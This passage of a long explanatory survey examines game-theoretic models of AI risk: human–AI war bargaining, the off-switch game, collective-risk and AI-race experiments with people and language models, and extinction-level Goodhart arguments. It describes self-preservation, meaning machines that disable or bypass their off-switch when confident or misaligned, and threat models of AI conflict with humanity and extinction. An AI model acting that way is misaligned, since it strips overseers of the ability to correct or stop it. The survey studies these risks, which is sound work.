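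The game with a government also has an equilibrium in which each side attacks with a probability of about 77%. At that probability, the other side is indifferent between attacking and keeping the peace, so each side does better to keep the peace even if it thinks an attack is somewhat more likely than not. The result therefore suggests a bias towards peace, although the paper interprets it as a strong bias towards conflict.

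Finally, the writer gives each side a third option. The AI system can make itself useful and hard to remove, and the government can give it resources and a limited political role under supervision. If both sides choose their new options, each gets 4,800, the highest joint payoff in the table. The writer calls this the only equilibrium, but mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a side under attack gets 500 whether it fights back or uses its new option.

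### War as a failed bargain

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a way to divide them that both prefer to fighting. Political scientists developed this *bargaining model of war* for conflicts between states. Goldstein uses it in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to ask when people and AI systems would fail to agree on such a division.

Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would cost each of them 0.1, each expects 0.4 from fighting. That leaves 0.2 to divide, so a deal can make both better off. But if each side thinks its own chance of winning is 70%, each will insist on at least 0.6, and no division gives both of them that much. In general, no deal is possible if the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus both sides' costs. Here they add up to 1.4, and the limit is 1.2.

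In this model, conflict arises partly because nobody can measure the true odds. Neither side has to be aggressive, and both would prefer a deal if they knew the odds. In the running example, by contrast, a wrong estimate of q may lead to a bad choice but doesn't affect how dangerous the technology is.

In Goldstein's own version, war destroys a share of everything instead of imposing a fixed loss. If the share is 20%, two sides that each put their chance of winning at 70% will each insist on 0.56, a total of 1.12, so again there is no deal. If both sides agree that war would destroy at least half of everything, a deal exists however much they disagree about the odds, even if each is certain it would win.

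Goldstein expects unusually large disagreements between people and AI systems. A benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there are no similar wars to learn from. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff. Goldstein concedes that a quantity can be hard to estimate without causing disagreement, since both sides might be unsure in the same way. But people and AI systems may analyse evidence very differently, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may treat their own victory as certain. If war would destroy 20% of everything, such people would expect to get 80% by fighting. They would therefore offer an AI system at most 20%, which it would accept only if it put its own chance of winning at 25% or less. War games and better measurement of capabilities would help.

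Even if both sides agree on the odds of winning a war, a deal can also fail because those odds are about to change. Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 1, and the winner of a war keeps 80% of the resources from then on. People have a 90% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance later. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to them. If they wait, the AI system will be able to demand at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the second period. Even if it gave them everything in the first, they would get at most 1.28 in total, so they attack now. If their chance of winning fell only to 50%, they could get up to 1.6 by waiting, and a deal would be possible. Goldstein therefore recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow.

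The proposal to give AI systems property and contract rights has a drawback, because those rights would let them build up resources and power. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. They also argue that rights can't make conflict more likely, because conflict is practically certain without them. This argument holds only if the game without rights is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is a coordination game, peace is already possible, and rights that strengthened the AI side could make conflict more likely.

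The two sides may also struggle to limit a war once it has started. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, so Goldstein suggests creating an equivalent, for example by publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers.

Goldstein also discusses an off-switch. Accepting an off-switch gives people power over the system, so the system can't trust them to keep whatever they promised in return. But this assumes the system has goals of its own to protect.

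### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine whose only objective is to do what is best for a person, but which is uncertain what that is. The result is a theorem about an idealised machine, not a finding about existing systems.

The machine moves first. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.7 to the action being worth +1 to the person and 0.3 to it being worth −2.

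| What the machine does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts immediately | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Proposes the action and waits | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 |

Waiting is best because a rational person allows the action only if it is good for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine facing such a person never does better by bypassing them, and does strictly worse if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This result depends on the person's choice carrying information, not on the exact probabilities. If the person pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.05, and the machine would act.

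The theorem is much less robust if people make mistakes. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch. In the example above, waiting is better as long as the person chooses wrongly less than about 46% of the time. But if the machine is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 0.97 and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 0.99. The machine will then bypass the person if their error rate is above 2%, or if the delay lowers the payoff by more than 0.02. A machine therefore has the least reason to let people switch it off when it is confident, even if it is wrong and they most need to.

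Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error with a formula in which people rarely make mistakes when the stakes are high, and describe the machine's beliefs with a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic. It derives the machine's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that this choice depends on only five statistics.

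*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the original analysis wasn't fully game-theoretic. It uses a *signalling game*, in which one player has private information and the other draws conclusions from that player's actions. It also warns that a machine has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what people want and knows they are irrational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds two requirements beyond uncertainty. A machine with *incomplete preferences* cannot rank every pair of options. With *non-Archimedean utilities*, some things matter more than any amount of others. A machine that valued human control in this way would still wait when the loss from waiting exceeded 0.02.

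The philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons why even an uncertain machine might not defer. It might not value learning, and it might not be certain of learning what people actually want. The maxmin player who would give up some payoff to avoid seeing an ambiguous test result has the first problem. The two problems can also combine. Suppose a maxmin machine thinks a person's error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 60%. Waiting could then be worth as little as −0.08, so the machine acts and gets 0.1, even if its best guess of the error rate is only 20%.

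The theorem also assumes that engineers have already built a machine whose goal is to satisfy people's preferences. Salib and Goldstein's model covers the case where they fail. A machine that gets a payoff of 1 from acting, whatever the effect on people, has an expected payoff of only 0.7 if it waits for permission, so it will disable the switch however uncertain it is about people's preferences.

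## What people and language models do in catastrophe games

Most of the models described so far assume that players work out which choice is best for them and expect their rivals to do the same. Researchers have tested this assumption by paying people to play games in which a whole group can lose its money at once. They have also put language models in similar games.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

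In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran a game they called the *collective-risk social dilemma* with 30 groups of six students. Each student started with €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they had a 90% chance of losing what they had left in ten of the groups, 50% in another ten and 10% in the rest.

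A fair share was €20, so a student who paid it in a successful group kept €20. If nobody paid, each student could expect to keep €4 at a risk of 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Paying was therefore worthwhile for the group only if the risk was above 50%. Five of the ten groups reached the target at 90%, one did at 50%, and none did at 10%. More groups succeeded at higher risk, as theory predicts, but half still failed at 90%, where a student could expect five times as much from success as from nobody paying. At that risk the students face a coordination game, and one who doubts that the others will pay has good reason not to pay either.

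The students could not discuss their plans. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later experiment in which a computer made three of the six players pay the maximum for three rounds while the others paid nothing. The players who had paid nothing were left richer, but they continued to pay much less than the others. When players could announce their planned payments, groups were far more likely to reach the target, because the rich promised to make up the difference and the poor believed them.

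### Not knowing what triggers the disaster

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let all groups communicate and varied what the players knew about the disaster. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into 40 groups of ten.

Each student had €20 in reserve and €11 to spend on poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip anyone bought paid each of the ten students €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each student lost a further sum. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

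In some groups, students knew only a range for the loss, the number of chips needed, or both. Every value in a range was equally likely, and a spinning wheel picked one after the students had chosen.

| Loss per student | Chips needed | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €15 | 150 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
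| €10 to €20 | 150 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| €15 | 100 to 200 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups did no worse when they did not know the size of the loss, but all 20 groups that did not know how many chips would prevent it suffered the loss. Disaster was certain for 16 of them. The other four lowered the chance of disaster to between 80% and 93%, but they also lost when the wheel was spun.

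Theory predicts this difference. Suppose the target is 150 chips and nine students buy 15 each. The tenth student could save €6 by buying none, but would give up €0.75 in payments from the chips and lose at least €10 in the disaster. Buying is better even if the wheel lands on the smallest loss, so uncertainty about the loss doesn't change the student's best choice.

If the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to each student, or €0.20 including the €0.05 each student is paid per chip. The ten students together gain €2 from a chip that costs €1, so the group does best by buying all 200. But the student who pays the €1 gets back only €0.20, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The cheap chips don't help, because buying all of them gets the group only to 100.

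The theory predicts that nobody will buy any chips in this case, but only about three in ten students bought none, and slightly more bought exactly the ten cheap ones. When students knew the target, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and in each of the two groups that failed, one person had broken a pledge. When they didn't know the target, more than three quarters bought fewer than they had pledged, and many had made proposals and pledges mainly to encourage others to buy.

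### How much uncertainty is too much

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated how uncertain the target can be before cooperation breaks down. If the target could lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, contributing one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/R. A student who stands to lose €15 therefore gains, on average, €(15/R + 0.05) from contributing that chip. This covers the chip's €1 cost only if R is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8.

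| Chips needed | Buyer's gain from a €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Not applicable | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Behaviour changed sharply where the formula predicts. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that did not guarantee their safety still had at least a 30% chance of escaping disaster. With a range of 140 to 160, every group met disaster. The paper reports on 500 students, but its results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match those from 2012, so those 20 groups are probably the ones from the 2012 experiment.

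The formula also implies that players can sustain cooperation under more uncertainty if the disaster is worse. With a loss of €95 instead of €15, buying would be worthwhile even if the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Neither experiment tested this, but it matters for AI, where the loss could be enormous.

In the running example, doubt about D is like doubt about the students' loss. The example has no trigger point, because q is the same however far a builder goes. A trigger point for AI might be the level of capability beyond which nobody could control a system. Companies would have strong reasons to stay below this level if they knew it, but otherwise each could conclude that one more step adds only a little danger, most of which falls on others. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know their safety threshold exactly, which probably makes keeping pace with safety research look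 easier than it would be.

### Uncertainty in a repeated game

Barrett and Dannenberg's students chose only once, but governments and companies can watch one another and adjust. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore used Milinski's ten-round game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, divided into 40 groups. Each group could make proposals and pledges twice. A group that missed its target lost 90% of its remaining money.

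| Target | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 from round 6 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 from round 6 | $124 | 61% |

Groups given the narrowest range paid significantly more in the second half of the game than groups whose range stayed wide. Their chance of avoiding disaster was also higher, at 61% compared with 42%, but with only ten groups of each kind this difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups with the narrowest range paid the $132 that would have made them safe, although this required just $2 more per person than the fair share of a $120 target.

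Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the target undermines cooperation, though less than in a game played once. Their own calculations suggest that uncertainty mostly made safety too expensive, rather than making people less willing to pay for it. If the target could be anywhere from $0 to $240, a group would have to pay all its money to be sure of avoiding disaster. Even a fully united group would do best to pay about $107 and accept a 56% chance of disaster. The groups paid $101, close to this ideal and almost nine times the $11 predicted for self-interested players.

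All these players knew that every target in their range was equally likely, which is much more than anyone knows about AI. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports on experiments that withheld such probabilities. Some found that groups did worse without them, while others found no significant difference.

### A race between safe and unsafe development

In 2020, The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts published a game that models an AI race. In each round, every company chooses between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The winner gets a large prize, but an unsafe company may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. The disaster hurts only the company that took the risk, unlike the catastrophe in the running example.

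Suppose unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast and the prize is much larger than the earnings from each round. Two unsafe companies finish sooner than two safe ones, so their expected winnings per round are 1.5 × (1 − p) times as high, where p is the probability of disaster. Both would prefer both being safe if p is above one third. But a safe company cannot win the prize against an unsafe rival. A company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe should therefore choose safety only if p is above about 78%.

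Elias Fernández Domingos and Han tested a version of this game with people they recruited online, and reported the results in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Two players compete for at least five rounds, after which each round has a 20% chance of being the last. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Players also earn points in every round:

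| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points. If the players are level, each gets 50. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser keeps its points and faces no setback.

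Domingos and Han predicted before collecting the data that people would choose more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. People's tolerance for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices either.

The rules help explain why so many people were unsafe even at 90%. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win. In a race of nine rounds, that one unsafe round carries a 10% chance of a setback and gives an expected payoff of about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying level.

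The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. When the players were level and a player had just chosen safely, the odds that the player's next choice would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely as if the rival had chosen safely. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step a player was ahead, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis included the player's first choice of the game. After a round in which only the player had chosen unsafely, a larger lead was associated with slightly more unsafe play.

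Domingos and Han suggest that people took risks because they feared falling behind. People could also have taken the same risks out of simple calculation, since a player who expects to lose has nothing to fear from a setback. Domingos and Han acknowledge that they found the patterns in people's choices only after their original predictions had failed, and that these patterns don't establish what caused the choices.

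### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this race, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people had been unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

The models also differed in how they responded to the risk. The table gives unsafe choices over the whole race for five of them.

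| Model | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe when the maximum was 10% and almost never did when the maximum was high. It played unsafe 33% of the time overall, which suggests that it also played safe at 60%. This is close to the best policy for two copies of the same model, because mutual safe play gives a higher payoff than mutual unsafe play once the maximum is above about 13%.

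GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people but did not play like them. People responded mainly to what their rival had just done, while nothing Pham and colleagues measured predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. Individual people also varied much more. A computer sorted everyone's play into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

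Instructions had a very large effect on the models' choices. Pham and colleagues told each model about the executive running its company, whose appetite for risk they set at one of six levels. The rate of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher at the highest level than at the lowest, depending on the model. A company could therefore get safe or unsafe choices from the same model by changing a sentence in its instructions.

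The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a full comprehension test only to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. They also replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Retelling the same game as a different story then changed this model's choices by up to 34 percentage points when P meant safe, but not at all when Q did.

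### Strategic choices in safety scenarios

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 short scenarios that GPT-5.1 wrote from a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. Each scenario has the payoffs of a standard two-player game, and the same model chooses for both sides.

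The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of scenarios. They did so in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas, with rates ranging from 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. They did so in 57% of stag hunts, where mutual restraint is stable, and in 77% of games of *chicken*, where each side wants the other to give way but mutual aggression is worst for both.

Cobben and colleagues count the other 39% as failures, but racing in a prisoner's dilemma is the best choice for a player who cares only about its own payoff. A minister might reasonably want an adviser to consider that the rival may race. The stag hunts are better evidence of a problem, because GPT-5.2 reached the best outcome in only 31% of them, even though neither side could have gained by abandoning that outcome.

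Presenting the scenarios as games made the models choose more selfishly. Adding numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken scenarios lowered the rate of socially best outcomes by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When the models saw the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas without a story, they chose the selfish equilibrium 91% of the time.

Cobben and colleagues also added institutions to the scenarios. Across all the games, a trusted mediator who privately recommended actions to each side raised the rate of socially best outcomes by 31 percentage points. In the game of chicken, mutual aggression rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with binding contracts, as models that expected the other side to give way often pressed ahead.

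### From the laboratory to companies and governments

The students in Magdeburg could lose at most €20 to a disaster, and none of these experiments put a country or a life at risk. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that they never mentioned climate change to their students, so the results should apply to any group trying to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. They describe the chips as a metaphor for what countries must do. They add that real negotiations have followed the same pattern. In 2009 governments agreed to limit warming to 2°C, then promised cuts that were too small to meet that limit. But disputes over who should pay, or voters' dislike of higher energy prices, could have led to the same result.

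Companies and governments also differ from students in how they make decisions. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) note that in climate talks between elected governments, negotiators decide for the people affected. A negotiator may be tougher or more cautious than the voters at home, and can consult experts for months before deciding.

Comparisons between versions of a game are more likely to apply elsewhere than the exact figures are. Students from the same university cooperated or failed depending on how precisely they knew the target, which is good evidence that this kind of uncertainty matters. The limit of 15.8 chips comes from the prices in the experiment, so it can't be used to estimate how precisely companies would need to know where the danger from AI begins. Domingos and Han's race is less informative about shared catastrophes because each player risked only its own points. Domingos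 and Han list this as a limitation, along with the short race and the lack of regulators and reputations.

The experiments with language models provide evidence about the models, which matters if governments ask them for advice or let them act. But choosing an option in a story is different from acting in the world, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Cobben and colleagues looked for signs of such recognition in the written reasoning of ten models and found them in 0.34% of cases, though a model could recognise a test without writing it down. Pham and colleagues say their findings apply only to the models, prompts and settings they tested. One sentence about risk strongly changed the results, so a government would need to test a model with the instructions it planned to use.

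## What formal models add to safety reasoning and what they hide

Researchers can test some game-theoretic predictions by paying students to play the game, but they can't test predictions about human extinction experimentally. The case for modelling AI risk therefore depends largely on whether models improve people's reasoning. A modeller has to state assumptions that a written argument can leave vague, and readers can change an assumption and recalculate the result. But a modeller can also leave out whatever is hard to express mathematically, and readers may trust the answer because it looks mathematical.

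### What writing an argument down can reveal

Some people argue that their country must build superintelligence because whoever builds it first will win. Anyone who turns this into a payoff table has to enter what the winner gets. Entering a guaranteed prize W assumes that q, the chance of catastrophe, is zero, a premise left unstated in the original argument. Katzke and Futerman use very little mathematics to expose another premise, that a rival about to lose would not start a war.

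A model can also show that a plausible conclusion doesn't follow. Two countries may keep racing even if both fear a catastrophe more than defeat. In the running example, a catastrophe is nine times as bad as defeat, yet both players build at q = 0.05, and they may still build at q = 0.2 if they don't trust each other.

Models also make disagreements easier to locate. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of informal essays, Sarah Kreps argues that moving faster towards AGI could help stability, while Miles Brundage argues that it invites disaster. Suppose AGI takes ten years normally and five in a race, each year before AGI arrives carries a risk of war, and racing raises the chance of a disastrous accident from 5% to 12%. Racing avoids five years of waiting but adds seven percentage points of accident risk, so it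 is safer only if the risk of war is above about 1.4% a year. If racing also made war 50% more likely each year, the threshold would double to 2.8%. These numbers are invented, but two people who disagree could use the calculation to see whether they disagree about war, accidents or the time saved.

Finally, a model can prove that something is possible. *Safety Not Guaranteed* shows that the danger between bitter rivals can fall when the weaker one catches up with the leader, because the weaker one cuts corners while it is behind. This one case refutes the claim that the danger always grows when a weaker rival catches up, but a government can't learn from it whether its own rivalry is of this kind.

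### The oil-platform model

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an online article, describes an encouraging precedent from a dispute over old oil platforms off California. Oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about what to do with the platforms. According to the article, a model then led 20 of 22 organisations to agree on one plan, which became law.

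Henrion, Bernstein and Swamy (2015), in *A Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms*, describe how the model worked. The oil companies' leases required them to remove all 27 platforms completely. The main alternative was to cut each one off 85 feet below the surface and leave the rest as an artificial reef. The model gives each option a score u between 0 and 1 on eight attributes, including cost, fish production and harm to marine mammals, and combines the scores:

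U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₈u₈

Users choose the weights w themselves. They give 100 to the attribute whose full range, from worst outcome to best, matters most to them, and rate the others against it. The model then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Partial removal was cheaper and did at least as well on every environmental attribute. Complete removal was slightly better for access to the ocean and much better on "strict compliance" with the leases. For the largest platform, strict compliance was the only attribute whose weight could reverse the model's recommendation by itself. As that weight rose from 0 to 100, the number of platforms for which complete removal came out best rose from none to all 27. Uncertainty about the cost of removal mattered much less. The model therefore showed that the disagreement was mostly about whether companies should have to keep their promise, a question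 that studies of fish could not settle.

The figure of 20 out of 22 is harder to confirm. Henrion and colleagues report a "near consensus" but give no count. California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 2503* (2010), the official analysis of the bill, lists seven organisations in favour and two against, the Environmental Defense Center and Sierra Club California. The bill passed the Senate 31 to 1 and the Assembly 68 to 2, according to Santa Barbara Independent's *Rigs-to-Reefs Bill on Governor's Desk*. Some of the agreement also came from a bargain over the savings from partial removal, which would be more than $500 million. The companies would give at least 55% of the savings to the state, mostly for ocean conservation.

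The plan has had little effect so far. Willon (2021) reported in *Failures of California's first plan to stop offshore oil drilling cast shadow* that no company had ever applied. One state senator blamed political compromises that had made the permit process almost unworkable. In early 2026, the state was proposing to remove one of the platforms, Holly, completely (Santa Barbara Independent, 2026). An environmental campaigner quoted by Willon said many companies found it cheaper to keep running a platform at a loss than to remove it. The model compared two kinds of removal, but companies could also delay removal. A game-theoretic model might have drawn more attention to that choice.

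The oil-platform model is a good precedent for finding out what people disagree about, but it gives little reason to expect them to agree about AI. Henrion and colleagues could estimate the likely errors in their costs from 40 earlier projects, in which actual costs averaged about 12% more than expected. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* notes that one expert may put a probability at 15% where another says 80%. California also had savings to share and a legislature that could change the rules, while rival countries have no common legislature.

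### False precision and convenient choices

The same article turns Carlsmith's chain of steps towards an AI catastrophe into an interactive model. The median estimate among expert reviewers is 9.15%, which looks more precise than it is. If every probability in a six-step chain were a tenth lower, a total of 9.15% would fall to 4.9%. The article expresses doubt that anyone could credibly base a decision on an average of such different opinions, so it also shows their spread, with about one expert in ten above 17%. The spread is better than a single number, but it shows only how much the experts disagree, and they could all be wrong in the same direction.

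Modellers may also leave out what they can't easily measure. Henrion and colleagues warn against this. They included strict compliance in their model partly to represent concerns that were hard to quantify, such as long-term pollution and gradual damage to the marine ecosystem. Without it, the model would have ranked partial removal first for every platform, and the analysis would have omitted the opponents' main objection.

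A modeller who wants a particular answer can often get it by changing the model's assumptions, without changing any numbers. In the build-or-pause game at q = 0.2, someone who favours a pause could assume that the two players' systems fail independently, which turns a coordination game into a harmony game. Someone who favours building could assume that the rival will certainly build. Both assumptions are defensible, and a reader who sees only one version can't tell how many others the author tried. The models that give different answers about whether a worse catastrophe deters a race also differ mostly in their assumptions.

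### How talk of a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argue that describing AI development as a race, like an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They also suggest looking for descriptions that encourage cooperation.

Their worry applies to some games more than others. At q = 0.2, a player in the running example should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to pause. If constant talk of a race lowers its estimate from 60% to 30%, it builds, although nothing about the technology has changed. The rival then has a reason to build too. At q = 0.05, the talk makes no difference because both would have built anyway.

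*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article based on a paper written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how companies have used the idea of an AI race. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 campaigners against a Californian bill to require safety tests warned that it would help China take the lead. The American government begins its 2025 AI plan by saying that the country is in a race for global dominance. At a conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

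This is good evidence that talk of a race affects politics, but the evidence concerns companies and governments rather than game theorists. Several formal models have weakened the case for racing by showing that mutual restraint can be stable. Even so, a model with two identical players called the United States and China assumes that each wants to win as much as the other. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, although the latest five-year plan does mention exploring ways to develop AGI.

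Suppose winning or losing the race matters only a fifth as much to China, so that its W is 0.2 while America's is 1. D is 9 for both, and q is 0.05. China would now pause if America did, since building alone would be worth −0.26 to it. But America builds whatever China does, so China does better to build too, getting −0.45 instead of −0.64. An observer would see two countries racing, as in the original game. But here, unlike in that game, a binding American commitment to pause would be enough to stop both.

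### Whether extinction is too complex to model

A model simple enough to solve may be too simple to include the danger. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI system pursued it to the extreme. They call this *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, after Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They ask what a model would have to include to help test the hypothesis, without taking a position on whether it is true.

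In their analogy, Alice builds a rocket and points it at the Moon. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model for testing Bob's argument can be inaccurate in many ways, but it has to include the Moon's motion. If Alice uses a model with a stationary Moon, she can't find out whether Bob is right, even if her calculations are flawless.

The argument for extinction has four steps:

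- People can't specify exactly what they value, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms.
- A system with a slightly wrong goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
- Enough disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their surroundings to survive. The system might also kill people to stop them from interfering.
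- Restrictions won't hold a powerful enough system. It could act through people, build copies or tools, break the restrictions physically, or do something nobody had foreseen.

Kovarik and colleagues derive a condition from each step and add two general ones. The table applies all six to the build-or-pause game.

| Condition | Does the build-or-pause game meet it? |
|---|---|
| The modeller tried to represent the subject accurately | For rivalry between builders, yes; for the behaviour of an AI system, no |
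| Things people care about are not basic elements of the model | No: "catastrophe" is a basic outcome with a payoff of −D |
| Almost anything in the environment can be changed or dismantled | No: the game has no physical environment |
| Some outcome represents human extinction | Yes, if D stands for everyone's death |
| The system has at least one of the four ways around restrictions | No |
| Experts can find a nearly optimal strategy and prove that it is one | Yes |

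A model can meet the fifth condition by including other agents that respond flexibly to the AI system, by letting the system copy itself, by making every restriction part of the environment, or by allowing events that the system's designer didn't know were possible. The game's two players at most respond to each other, and the AI system never does anything. Repeating the game would not change that.

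The game meets the last condition, and fails the others, largely because it is so simple. Each player has two choices and the modeller has already labelled the outcomes, so solving the game takes only two comparisons. To make extinction a consequence of the system's actions, a modeller would need to include people and objects that the system could rearrange, and then work out the system's best strategy. Researchers could still experiment with a model that failed the last condition, but they couldn't prove results about it rigorously.

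Other simple environments also fail to meet the conditions. Players of the boat-racing game *Coast Runners* can crash a boat, but nothing in the game represents extinction. The simulated people in *The Sims* are too inflexible to count as agents that the system could act through. A perfect simulation of the real world would meet every condition except the last.

Kovarik and colleagues conclude that a model meeting the first five conditions may be too complex to analyse. Experiments might require building increasingly powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the hypothesis is true. Extinction from AI could therefore be a real risk that existing scientific methods can't detect.

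They suggest this is possible but have not proved it. They also suggest that researchers might divide the question into simpler parts, and cite work by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on what happens when a goal leaves out some of the things people value. For example, suppose people need two goods, x and y, which draw on the same fixed supply of 1, and their welfare is x × y. An AI system's only goal is to increase x.

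| Share given to x | Welfare if people need both goods (x × y) | Welfare if either good will do (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the middle column, mild pursuit of the wrong goal does little harm and extreme pursuit destroys everything. In the last column, even extreme pursuit does no harm. The arithmetic proves that the destructive outcome is possible, but whether it is likely depends on which column is more like the world. Researchers can gather evidence on individual steps of the argument without building a superintelligent system, for example from the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Such evidence may not show whether the steps would all hold at once for a much more capable system.

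The main consequence for race models is that they can't help anyone estimate q. They can only show what rivals have reason to do if q has a particular value. A race model that leaves out how an AI system could kill everyone is not evidence that the system couldn't do so.

### An older dispute over climate models

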